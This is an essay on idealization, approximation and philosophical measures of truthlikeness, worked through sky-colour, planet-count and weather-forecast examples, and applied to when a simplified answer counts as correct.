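# Idealization, approximate truth and the standard for a correct simplified answer

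## When a simplified answer counts as correct

A simplified answer departs from the full answer so that the person asking can follow it or use it. The full answer is the most complete and accurate one the speaker could give, whether or not the asker could follow it. Teachers, doctors and weather forecasters routinely give simplified answers. Scientists also give them to one another when they calculate with frictionless planes and perfectly spherical planets, knowing that neither exists. Philosophers of science study this practice as idealization and approximate truth, and mostly ask how a partly false description can explain or predict anything. Anyone who answers people who know less faces a narrower question, which is how far an answer may depart from the full answer and still be correct.

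*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) raises the question of when a simplified answer counts as correct for AI systems that only answer questions. If someone asks such a system who will win an election, a list of the positions of atoms could be more accurate than any pollster's forecast, but it would be useless to a person who wanted a name. People want what the paper calls "informative accuracy". An informative answer has to leave out nearly everything and will often distort some of what remains, and at the time nobody had defined how much distortion to permit. The problem isn't specific to machines, because a political scientist who somehow knew where all the atoms were would face it too.

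### Omission, approximation and idealization

Most people learn a short answer to why the sky is blue, and the full answer is much longer. The US weather and oceans agency, NOAA, gives the short version in *Why Is the Sky Blue?*, a page for pupils of about ten to fourteen. Roughly summarized, it is that gases and particles in the air scatter sunlight in all directions, and they scatter blue light more than other colours because it travels as shorter waves.

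The fuller explanation starts with a law that Lord Rayleigh worked out in 1871, which says that the strength of this kind of scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. Violet light has a shorter wavelength than blue, so the air scatters it even more strongly. The sky looks blue rather than violet because sunlight contains less violet than blue and human eyes respond to it less, according to Scientific American's *Why is the sky blue?*. Ozone also makes the sky bluer by absorbing light around the orange part of the spectrum. Lange, Rozanov and von Savigny (2023), in *Revisiting the question "Why is the sky blue?"*, simulated the sky with and without ozone, placed both colours on a standard colour chart and compared how far each lay from white. Ozone accounted for about 3% of the blue straight overhead when the Sun was high, and for 66% when the Sun was on the horizon.

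A speaker can simplify the explanation of why the sky is blue by omission, which means leaving something out while saying nothing false (philosophers also call this abstraction). For example, "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red" is true but leaves out ozone, violet light and the human eye.

An approximation, by contrast, is a claim that is strictly false but close to the true value or description. For example, the claim that all the blue in the sky overhead comes from scattering is false at any hour, but at midday it is off by only about 3%.

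The speaker might instead ask the listener to imagine an atmosphere that contains only air molecules. This is an idealization, a deliberately false assumption that makes a thing simpler than it is. Researchers use this idealization too. Lange and colleagues recount that in 1974 a team studying the twilight sky compared five model atmospheres, one of which contained only light-scattering molecules.

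Approximation and idealization are easy to confuse because both involve saying something false. In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher John Norton (2011) distinguished them by what the speaker is describing. An approximation is an inexact description of the thing itself. An idealization introduces a second thing, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. For example, the sentence about scattering describes the real sky inexactly, but it is exactly right about an imaginary sky without ozone.

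Speakers do not always make clear whether they are offering an approximation or an idealization. Further down, NOAA's page tells pupils that the wavelengths other than blue and violet arrive "unscattered by the atmosphere". But by the fourth-power law and the page's own figures of about 750 nanometres for red light and 400 for violet, red light is still scattered about a twelfth as much as violet. The sentence could be a rough approximation, or it could describe a simpler air that lets red light through untouched, and a pupil has no way to tell which.

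A simplified answer that only leaves something out contains nothing false, so the question is whether the missing part mattered to the asker. Someone might explain the blue of the sky by saying that air scatters blue light more than red, without mentioning ozone. That omission hardly matters at midday, but at sunset it leaves out the larger cause of the blue overhead, even though the explanation is still true.

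Whether a simplified claim stays true also depends on which words the speaker drops. If "A and B" is true, then A is still true without B. But dropping a restriction makes a claim broader, and the broader claim may be false. For example, "blue light scatters more than red" is true, but it becomes false if "red" is broadened to "other colours", because violet scatters more than blue.

Philosophers disagree about whether leaving something out can make a description false. Martin Thomson-Jones held that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood" while abstraction "involves the omission of a truth" (quoted in Stuart and Kozlov 2024, *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, others, including Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, allow an abstraction to be false, for instance when it neglects a factor that makes a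 causal difference. The disagreement seems to be largely about terminology. A speaker who describes the sky as having no ozone has said something false, whatever we call it, but one who doesn't mention ozone has not.

It is hard to say how close an approximation must be to count as correct. Norton doubts that a single standard fits every case, since a 10% error may be a good result in one context and a gross mismatch in another.

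An idealization needs a further check, because the asker may attribute the wrong features of the imagined thing to the real one. In Norton's example, a clay brick stands in for a wooden block. The brick is a good guide to how the block stacks but a bad guide to whether the block floats.

He also gives a geometrical example in which an imagined object gives a worse answer than a number alone. Stretching a ball of radius 1 in one direction produces an ever longer ellipsoid, whose ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. That number is almost exactly right for any very long ellipsoid. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid therefore gives an answer about 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further doesn't remove the error.

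### Three senses of "correct"

In the strict sense, a correct answer is a true one. This sense is the easiest to state, but it fits ordinary practice poorly. It makes the midday answer wrong because of a 3% error, and nearly every reported measurement wrong too. It also makes the list of atoms and the sunset explanation without ozone correct.

People also call an answer correct when it is close to the truth. By this standard, "all the blue overhead comes from scattering" counts as correct at midday but not at sunset, which seems right. We can measure how close a single quantity is by subtracting it from the true value. An answer that mixes right and wrong claims instead requires an account of truthlikeness, or how close a claim comes to the whole truth about a matter, and such accounts are hard to build.

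In *Abandoning Veritism*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik distinguishes between requiring a finished description to be approximately true and requiring the same of the assumptions behind it. The ideal gas law approximately describes how many real gases behave, although it assumes that gas particles exert no forces on one another, which is true of no real gas. Potochnik wants the description to be approximately true but does not require this of the assumption.

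A simplified answer must also fit its purpose. Potochnik gives examples from biology. A biologist who wants to know why cooperation is advantageous can use game theory and leave out the genetics by assuming that traits spread in proportion to their success. A colleague who wants to know how the cooperative trait arose in a population has to include the genetics. Neither has made a mistake. Similarly, a pupil who wonders why the sky isn't white can ignore ozone, but a scientist trying to measure ozone from the colour of the midday sky depends entirely on the 3% that the pupil's answer neglects.

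Fitness for purpose is too weak a standard on its own, however. A parent who tells a toddler that the electric socket bites gives an answer that serves its purpose, but nobody would call it correct. An answer can also be true but useless. A standard for simplified answers therefore has to specify which of these merits to require, and probably how to combine them.

### What the speaker knows and the asker does not

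The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes idealized models as involving a deliberate simplification or distortion. An idealization differs from a mistake because it is deliberate. Physicists who idealize know what they have falsified and can usually say where the falsehood begins to matter.

Norton's example of a falling body shows how much that knowledge is worth. Let a body of unit mass fall from rest through a medium that resists it weakly, with a friction coefficient k. Its speed v changes at the rate g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and after a time t the speed is

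v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

For small k and early times, the first term accounts for nearly all of the velocity, so a physicist writes v = gt. One can read this equation as an approximation of the real fall or as an exact description of an imaginary fall in a vacuum. Either way, the physicist knows which terms were discarded. If k is 0.1 per second, gt is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten. The physicist can predict this error and put the friction back, which philosophers call de-idealization.

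A physicist might tell someone who has never seen the equation that a falling body gains 9.8 metres per second every second. This statement leaves out k and gives no hint that it holds only over a limited range. Asked how fast a body is falling after one minute, this person will multiply and get 588 metres per second, well above the speed of sound. The reasoning follows correctly from what the physicist said, but the body is actually falling at about 98 metres per second.

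An asker can sometimes spot the fault in a simplified answer. A child who knows the order of the colours in a rainbow may notice that if shorter waves scatter more, the sky should be violet, a question NOAA's page addresses further down. But a child won't work out that the explanation leaves out ozone. An asker without the background can't tell an unlabelled idealization from a plain fact or a mistake.

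Any standard based on fitness for purpose is awkward to apply, because it requires knowing both what the answer is for, which only the asker knows, and where it is false, which only the speaker knows. The speaker may therefore have to guess whether the asker will use the answer in a case where it is false.

A proof can be confirmed correct before people fully understand it. In November 2026 the American company Physical Superintelligence announced that its AI research system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing since 2009, on the third day of work. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed the result. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were still studying the proof and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026),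 a Ukrainian news report.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, explains it at several levels of detail in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The exact statement concerns polynomials of degree d that map a string of bits to a number between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has constant variance, then at least one input bit has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), where influence measures how much the value depends on that bit and poly(d) is some polynomial in d. A consequence that is easier to follow is that, for yes-or-no questions and on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot use superpolynomially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson's version "for dummies" is that the theorem rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts did not believe in anyway. He adds that it does not refute quantum supremacy,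 the claim that quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones at some tasks.

Aaronson had reason to add the words "on most inputs". Without them, the consequence becomes a much larger claim that the proof does not support. According to InternetUA, quantum computers may still have a large advantage on specially structured problems such as factoring big numbers. Aaronson could shorten the statement safely because he knew which words it needed to stay correct. But in those first days, hardly anyone could have judged a one-paragraph account of *why* the conjecture holds, had the AI system offered one. Lean's certificate would not have helped, because it covers the proof, not a paragraph about it.

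The first cases are planets, weather and a pendulum, where one can try to measure how far an answer is from the truth. Next are gases, Bohr's atom and the remark that France is hexagonal, where a false statement seems to be useful. These are followed by the explanation of a refused loan, medical summaries by language models, and Armstrong's proposal to give the asker an exam.

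## Measuring closeness to the truth with planets and weather

The Sun has eight planets. A person who says there are nine is wrong, but a person who says there are nine billion is much further from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives this example and also compares true answers. "Between seven and nine" and "zero or more" are both true, but only the first is informative about the solar system.

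"Nine" is arguably also a better answer than "zero or more", even though it is false and "zero or more" is true. An asker who hears "nine" ends up with nearly the right number, whereas "zero or more" leaves them no better off. If that judgement is right, a false answer can sometimes bring an asker closer to the truth than a true one can.

Claims that don't involve numbers can also be compared for closeness to the truth. Copernicus thought that the planets move in circles, which is false. According to a summary of the subject on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, his theory still seems better than the claim that planets move in orbits, which is true but not very informative.

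Truthlikeness differs from probability, though the two are easy to confuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* explains, the claim that there are zero or more planets has the highest possible probability but is far from the whole truth (the complete true answer to the question). A speaker who cared only about never being wrong would give many answers like that.

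Subtraction only works for single numbers, and philosophers have spent about sixty years looking for a measure that works for other answers.

### Popper's definition and its failure

Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He held that science advances by refuting its theories, so he expected most theories to turn out false. Replacing one false theory with another could be progress if the new one was closer to the truth, so he needed to explain how that was possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought the idea mattered most for theories that are "at best approximations".

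His definition uses the logical consequences of a claim, which are all the statements that follow from it. The true ones make up its truth content and the false ones its falsity content. A false claim has both. For example, "there are nine planets" entails the truth that there are more than five and the falsehood that there are more than eight. Popper counted claim A as closer to the truth than claim B if either of these holds:

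- A has all of B's true consequences and some more, and has no false consequence that B lacks.
- A has only some of B's false consequences and no others, and keeps all of B's true ones.

This works well enough for true claims. If "hot" and "hot and rainy" are both true, "hot and rainy" is closer to the truth because it implies everything "hot" implies and more.

Popper's definition doesn't work for false claims, which were the ones he cared about. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false claim is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two halves, using two false claims, A and B.

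Suppose first that A improves on B by having an extra true consequence, *a*. Since A is false, it also has at least one false consequence, *f*. So A entails "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. B can't entail "*a* and *f*", because then it would entail *a*. A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, and Popper's definition doesn't allow that.

Now suppose that A improves on B by avoiding one of B's false consequences, *g*, but still has some false consequence *f*. The statement "if *f*, then *g*" is true, because logicians count an if-statement as true whenever its first part is false. B entails this statement because B entails *g*. A can't entail it, because A entails *f*, and the two together would give *g*. A therefore lacks a true consequence that B has, and again fails the test.

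Suppose the day is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicts cold, rainy and windy, and another predicts cold, dry and still. The first forecaster obviously did better. But Popper's definition doesn't rank the two forecasts, because only the first implies the false statement "it is cold and rainy", and only the second implies the true statement "if it is cold, it is dry". Counting consequences doesn't help either, because each forecast has 64 true and 64 false ones if we treat logically equivalent statements as one.

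Popper's definition also implies that no false claim can be closer to the truth than a tautology, such as "it is hot or it is not", because every false claim has some false consequences and a tautology has none. By this definition, "nine planets" could never be closer to the truth than an answer with no content.

One response is to compare only truth content and ignore falsity content. But then anyone can make a false claim count as closer to the truth by adding nonsense to it. Philosophers call this the child's play objection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" comes out closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". The longer claim has an extra true consequence, that either there aren't nine planets or they are all made of green cheese. This consequence is true because there aren't nine planets.

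Popper accepted the proof and admitted his mistake. He did not conclude that the problem was hopeless, but he suspected that logic alone might not solve it and that a solution might need "a relativization to relevant problems". For a simplified answer, the relevant problem is presumably whatever the asker wants to know.

Other philosophers took the content approach, which keeps Popper's idea that truthlikeness depends only on whether a claim is true and how much it rules out. But "ten planets" and "ten billion planets" are both false and rule out about equally much, so on this approach they should be equally close to the truth, which is hard to believe.

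### Counting errors in a forecast

Tichý in 1974 and Risto Hilpinen in 1976 separately suggested starting from how much one possible situation resembles another. Philosophers call this the likeness approach. Tichý used a toy model of the weather with three features: it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. That makes eight possible kinds of day. The distance between two of them is the number of features on which they differ, so if the day is in fact hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy, windy" is at distance 1 and "cold, dry, still" at distance 3. (The count depends on using these three words for the weather, which became a famous objection.)

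An incomplete forecast is harder to score than a complete one because it allows several kinds of day. "Hot" allows four: hot, rainy and windy (distance 0); hot, rainy and still (1); hot, dry and windy (1); and hot, dry and still (2). To score "hot", we need a way to combine these four distances into one number.

Hilpinen looked only at the nearest and the farthest possibility. On his ordering, one claim is closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both and better on one. The distance to the nearest possibility measures how close the claim is to being true, and the distance to the farthest gives a rough idea of how informative it is.

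Tichý suggested averaging the distances of all the possibilities the claim leaves open, an approach Graham Oddie later developed. "Hot" then scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.0.

Ilkka Niiniluoto combined the nearest distance with the sum of all the distances. The sum grows as a claim leaves more possibilities open, so it penalizes vague answers more than the average does. In the simplest version, the min-sum score is halfway between the two numbers, so "hot" scores (0 + 4)/2 = 2.0.

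The table gives the results for ten answers when the day is hot, rainy and windy. Lower scores are better.

| Answer | True or false | Nearest | Farthest | Average | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy | True | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy, still | False | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hot | True | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hot, dry | False | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
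| Hot or cold | True | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Cold | False | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Cold, dry, windy | False | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cold, dry | False | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry, still | False | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Two of the averages differ from those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold". Those figures look like mistakes, since the four distances for "hot" add up to 4, for an average of 1.0. The correction affects the entry's example of a false claim that is closer to the truth than a true one. The entry compares "hot, rainy, still" (false) with "hot" (true), but the two tie at 1.0 on the average measure.

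In some other pairs, the false claim is closer to the truth. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa, 2018) compares a forecast that gets one feature wrong with a true statement of the form "cold or rainy". For the table's weather, the true statement would be "hot or rainy", which leaves six kinds of day open, with an average distance of 7/6, or about 1.17. The false forecast "hot, rainy, still" has a distance of 1.0, so it is slightly closer.

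For an answer that lists features, the average score is one point for each error plus half a point for each feature left out. An omitted feature adds half a point because half of the remaining possibilities have it right and half have it wrong. "Hot" leaves out two features and "hot, rainy, still" gets one wrong, so they tie at one point each.

Hilpinen's ordering doesn't rank "hot" against "hot, rainy, still", because "hot" has the better nearest possibility and "hot, rainy, still" has the better farthest one. More generally, his ordering never ranks a false claim above a true one, since every true claim has a nearest distance of 0. Popper's definition has the same fault. Averaging the nearest and farthest distances removes this fault but leaves out the possibilities in between.

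Min-sum has a different problem. "Cold and dry" scores 3.5, while "cold, dry and still" gets a better score of 3.0. A forecaster who has already made two errors can improve the score by making a third, because the gain in precision outweighs the loss in accuracy. This would be a bad incentive in any rule for speakers.

### Counting only the relevant consequences

Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, who take the consequence approach, thought Popper was right to count a theory's true and false consequences but wrong to count all of them. In a 2010 article in *Synthese*, they represent a theory as a "conjunction of parts", whereas the likeness approach represents it as a set of possible situations.

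Roughly, a relevant consequence is a basic statement, such as "it is rainy", or several basic statements joined by "or". It can't just add alternatives to something that already follows. If a forecast entails "dry", then "dry or hot" doesn't count because it adds no information.

This blocks both halves of the Tichý–Miller proof. The first half relied on "*a* and *f*", which merely joins two consequences already on the list. The second relied on "if *f*, then *g*", which is equivalent to "not *f*, or *g*" and so only adds an alternative to *g*. Once both are excluded, "cold, rainy, windy" has two relevant truths and one relevant falsehood, while "cold, dry, still" has three relevant falsehoods and no relevant truths, so the first forecast counts as closer to the truth.

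In its basic form, though, the approach still never ranks a false claim closer to the truth than a true one, even when the true one is a tautology. Schurz and Weingartner fixed this by weighting each relevant consequence and adding up the weights. The weights also preserve a principle Popper cared about, that the logically stronger of two true claims is closer to the truth. "Hot or dry" is stronger than "hot or dry or windy", and Cevolani and Festa calculate scores of 1/6 and 1/9 for the equivalent claims in their own example, where a higher score means closer to the truth.

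The average measure reverses the order. "Hot or dry" has an average distance of 1.5, the same as a tautology, while "hot or dry or windy" has 1.43, because adding "or windy" allows one more kind of day, which is fairly close to the truth.

This disagreement may not matter much in practice. The measures differ on either-or statements like "hot or dry or windy", which people seldom give as answers and which a speaker who knows the answer has little reason to make. Cevolani and Festa prove that for claims that just list true features, adding another true feature always improves the average score.

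### Is there a right way to score an incomplete answer?

Schurz and Weingartner object that the likeness approach allows many ways to extend the distances between single possibilities to whole claims. They see no objective way to choose among them, even if everyone agrees on those distances.

The three methods give different results for "hot" and "hot, rainy, still", even though they all use the same eight possibilities and the same distances. Hilpinen's ordering leaves the two answers unranked, and the average measure ties them. On min-sum, where a lower score is better, the false answer, "hot, rainy, still", scores 1.0 and "hot" scores 2.0. The min-sum result also depends on the choice of scale. Dividing the nearest distance by 3 and the sum by 12 puts both parts of the measure on a scale from 0 to 1. "Hot" then scores 0.17 and "hot, rainy, still" scores 0.21, so the true answer wins.

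The reply is to look for principles that any sensible measure should satisfy, and to see whether they leave only one measure standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* lists three:

- **Uniform distance.** If every possibility a claim leaves open is at the same distance from the truth, the claim is at that distance too.
- **Pareto.** Replacing one of the open possibilities with another that is at least as close to the truth never takes the claim further from the truth.
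- **Difference.** The effect of such a replacement depends on nothing except how far the old and the new possibility are from the truth and how many possibilities the claim leaves open.

Averaging satisfies all three, and Oddie proved that no other measure does. If some possibilities may count for more than others, the result is a weighted average.

Min-sum fails the uniform distance principle. Take the claim that the day is either cold, rainy and windy or hot, dry and windy. Each option contains one error, but the min-sum score of the whole claim is 1.5.

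Taking the midpoint of the nearest and farthest distances from the truth fails the difference principle. Consider a claim that leaves five possibilities open, at distances 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and another with distances 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both have a midpoint of 1.5, although most of the first claim's possibilities are nearer the truth. Averaging the distances separates the two claims, giving 1.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second.

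Of the three principles in this reply, uniform distance and Pareto are hard to reject. The difference principle is more open to dispute, because anyone who accepts all three has to give up either Popper's principle about stronger truths or the idea that a false claim can ever be closer to the truth than a true one. The second idea is a large part of the measure's purpose, so a supporter of averaging gives up Popper's principle.

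The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an independent argument against Popper's principle that more precise true claims are closer to the truth. The claims "there are between 10 and 20 planets", "there are between 11 and 20", and so on up to "there are 20" are all false, and each is more precise and further from the truth than the one before. Adding "or 8" to each claim makes them all true. Popper's principle then implies that the true claims get steadily closer to the truth, which would be strange when the nearly identical false ones get steadily further from it.

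This is a fair point against Popper, but averaging doesn't quite fit it either. If the true claims are supposed to get steadily worse, the average distance should keep rising. It rises from 6.4 for "8, or between 10 and 20" to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", but then falls to 6.0 for "8 or 20", because the correct number is now one of only two possibilities.

Cevolani and Festa offer a different kind of support for averaging, which they arrived at by accident while trying to repair Popper's idea. They measure how much a claim raises or lowers the share of possibilities in which each basic truth holds. If the share goes from a half to 1, the claim gets a full point for that truth, and if it drops to 0, the claim loses a point. The score is the average over all the basic truths. "Hot" gets 1, 0 and 0, and "hot, rainy, still" gets 1, 1 and −1, so both score 1/3. They prove that this measure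 always gives the same ranking as the average distance. It is reassuring that two such different starting points produce the same ranking, although both give equal weight to the same three features.

Zwart and Franssen (2007), in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, are more pessimistic about combining the approaches. Content and likeness mostly agree about true claims but conflict over false ones. For example, "cold, dry, still" beats "cold" on content, since it rules out more, and loses on likeness, since it contains more errors. Zwart and Franssen treat the two orderings like the ballots of two voters and adapt a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. They show that no general method of merging the two can meet three conditions at once:

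1. If both orderings prefer one claim to another, so does the merged ordering.
2. The merged ranking of two claims depends only on how the two orderings rank those claims.
3. Neither ordering always gets its way.

The theorem depends on how one defines the two approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Zwart and Franssen's definitions don't count Popper's own account as a content approach or Tichý's averaging as a likeness approach. Schurz and Weingartner argue that the conflict disappears if we think of claims as made up of parts.

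So averaging partly answers the objection from underdetermination. It is the best-supported extension, at least for someone who accepts the likeness approach, and it gives sensible results for answers that list features. But the argument for it rests on a principle that opponents can reject, and using a weighted average still requires choosing the weights.

### A rule for a speaker who knows the whole truth

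Some critics have argued that truthlikeness is useless in practice. If we can find out the truth, they say, we don't need to know what is close to it, and if we can't, we have no way to tell how close we are.

Neither half of this argument applies when a speaker knows the full answer but the asker can't follow it. The speaker can compare every possible answer with the truth, but still has to choose among answers that fall short of it. A natural rule is to *choose the most truthlike answer that the asker can understand*.

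Suppose a pupil needs a value for π and can work with one decimal place. "3.1" is false, since π is 3.14159…, and it is off by about 0.04. "Between 3 and 4" is true, but it leaves open every number in that range. If a = π − 3 and b = 4 − π, the average distance of those numbers from π is

(a² + b²)/2 ≈ (0.142² + 0.858²)/2 ≈ 0.38

The false answer is about nine times closer to the truth, and it is also more useful. For a wheel 10 metres across, using 3.1 for π gives a circumference of 31 metres, when the true figure is about 31.4, while knowing only that π is between 3 and 4 gives a range of 30 to 40 metres.

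However, the false answer wins partly because its rival is so vague. "Between 3.1 and 3.2" is also true, and its average distance from π is about 0.026, which is smaller than the distance for "3.1". So if the pupil can use a range, the rule favours a true answer. "3.1" is the best choice only for a pupil who needs one number to multiply by and can't manage another digit.

Leaving something out often works even better. Suppose again that the day is hot, rainy and windy, and the speaker is considering "hot, rainy, still", which scores 1.0. Dropping "still" leaves "hot and rainy", which is true and shorter, and lowers the score to 0.5.

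This holds for any answer that lists separate facts. The penalty is one point for an error and half a point for an omission, so removing an error always lowers the total by half a point. If the full answer has ten parts, an answer with nine parts right and one wrong has a penalty of 1.0, which is better than the 1.5 for a true answer that covers only seven parts. But deleting the wrong part lowers the penalty to 0.5. As long as the asker can do without that part, the speaker has no reason to say anything false.

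Omission is less helpful when the false part carries information the asker needs. A teacher who says the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle is wrong, because the orbit is an ellipse. But if the teacher leaves out the shape, the pupil may imagine a long, thin loop like a comet's path, which is much further from the truth than a circle. Usually a true alternative is just as easy, such as "nearly a circle". A speaker seems to need a falsehood only when the asker has to calculate or reason with something definite.

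The rule is less convincing when the speaker is unsure. Niiniluoto proposed estimating a claim's truthlikeness in that case by averaging its scores across the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that tomorrow will be hot and rainy and thinks there is a 60% chance of wind. On the average measure, "hot, rainy, windy" has an expected distance from the truth of 0.4, and "hot and rainy" has 0.5. By this method, the forecaster should predict wind without qualification, and the same goes for any probability above 50%. Most people would call that overconfident. Stating the 60% would be better, but scoring that answer requires a measure for degrees of belief.

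What the asker already believes can also make the rule fail. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that the number of planets is either 7 or 100, and then learns that it is greater than 7. This is true, but it leads them to conclude that there are 100 planets, which raises the average distance of their belief from the truth from 46.5 to 92. Scoring the answer on its own therefore isn't enough.

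The scores also don't reflect that an omission is easier for the asker to notice than an error. Someone who hears "hot and rainy" knows that the forecast didn't mention wind and can ask about it, but someone who hears "hot, rainy, still" has no reason to ask. An error counts as exactly twice as bad as an omission only because the scores average over the open possibilities. A speaker who considered what the asker can notice would probably want a heavier penalty for errors, which would make false answers win less often.

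The three features needn't matter equally. For a sailor, an error about the wind might count three times as much as one about heat or rain. "Hot, rainy, still" then scores 3.0, and "hot" scores 2.0, because leaving out the rain adds 0.5 and leaving out the wind adds 1.5. The two answers no longer tie, and the true one, "hot", counts as closer to the truth. Weighting the features is one way to follow Popper's suggestion of relating truthlikeness to the problem at hand, but the speaker has to know what the asker wants the forecast for before scoring the answers.

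## Describing the same weather in two vocabularies

Counting the errors in a forecast requires a list of features to check, which so far have been hot, rainy and windy. In 1974 David Miller, who had just helped to refute Popper's definition of truthlikeness, pointed out that a different list can give different counts for the same forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "most powerful and influential argument" against the likeness approach. It is also a problem for the rule that a speaker should choose the most truthlike answer the asker can understand, because which answer is most truthlike may depend on the choice of words.

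### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

The objection uses two invented words:

- Weather is *minnesotan* when it is hot if and only if it is rainy. A minnesotan day is therefore either hot and rainy or cold and dry.
- Weather is *arizonan* when it is hot if and only if it is windy. An arizonan day is either hot and windy or cold and still.

Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, rainy and windy can work out whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and vice versa. Suppose again that the day is hot, rainy and windy, and therefore also minnesotan and arizonan. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" gets only the temperature wrong. But a cold, rainy day isn't minnesotan and a cold, windy day isn't arizonan, so the same forecast gets all three conditions wrong in Miller's vocabulary.

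| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The order reverses because Miller's two terms, "minnesotan" and "arizonan", are both defined using temperature. Changing only "hot" to "cold" changes whether a day is minnesotan and whether it is arizonan, while changing all three ordinary features changes neither. A forecast that gets the temperature right has the same number of errors in either vocabulary.

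A true answer can also score worse in Miller's vocabulary. "Rainy" leaves four kinds of day open, and in ordinary words their average distance from the truth is 1.0. In Miller's words the four distances are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5. "Hot or cold", which is true of every day, also scores 1.5, so a correct forecast of rain would earn no credit in Miller's vocabulary.

Translating forecasts into another vocabulary doesn't change which ones are true or what follows from them. Miller argues that it shouldn't change how close they are to the truth either, but on Tichý's measure it can.

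Counting only relevant consequences, as Schurz and Weingartner do, doesn't avoid the problem, because the vocabulary determines which statements are basic and therefore which consequences are relevant. In Miller's vocabulary, "cold, dry, still" has two relevant truths and one relevant falsehood, and it counts as closer to the truth than "cold, rainy, windy".

### Why logic cannot choose between them

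It is tempting to reply that "rainy" is a simple idea and "minnesotan" a contrived compound. But someone who grew up with Miller's words could define ours in exactly the same way:

- Weather is rainy when it is hot if and only if it is minnesotan.
- Weather is windy when it is hot if and only if it is arizonan.

To this person, "rainy" is the contrived compound. The two sets of definitions have the same logical form, so any problem with "minnesotan" must be something other than its logic.

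Some concepts with this form are ordinary rather than contrived, and "the light is on" can be one of them. Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Suppose the light is on if and only if the two switches are in the same position. An electrician may describe the staircase by the positions of the two switches, while a resident may describe it by the top switch and the light. If both switches are in fact up, the light is on, and the claim "top down, bottom up" contains one error for the electrician but two for the resident, because it also implies that the light is off. "Both down" contains two errors for the electrician but only one for the resident, because it correctly implies that the light is on.

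### The same reversal with numbers

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, made a similar argument about numerical predictions. Popper later gave a simpler example, which Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, sets out. It has two pairs of quantities, and either pair determines the other:

p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x

x = q − 2p and y = 2q − 3p

| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
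| True values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |

Prediction 1 is closer to the truth on both x and y, and prediction 2 is closer on both p and q. Popper wrote that one was tempted to conclude that "physics is tottering". He was sure it wasn't, but he knew of no general way to avoid the problem.

Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't obviously help. Fitelson (2012), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, applies a variant of Miller's argument to degrees of belief. The philosopher James Joyce had argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because those that don't are needlessly inaccurate. His argument is in doubt if the accuracy of a degree of belief also depends on the vocabulary.

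Eyre's solution is to take account of uncertainty. If the measurement errors in x and y are independent and equally large, the errors in p and q are strongly correlated, because p and q both depend on x and y. A measurement that is too low on p will usually be too low on q as well. Prediction 1 misses in this way. Prediction 2 misses only p, which is a smaller error but a much less likely one. Once Eyre allows for the correlation, prediction 2 fits about 7.3 times worse than prediction 1, whichever pair of quantities one uses. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre 2024) extends this treatment to Miller's objection to Tichý.

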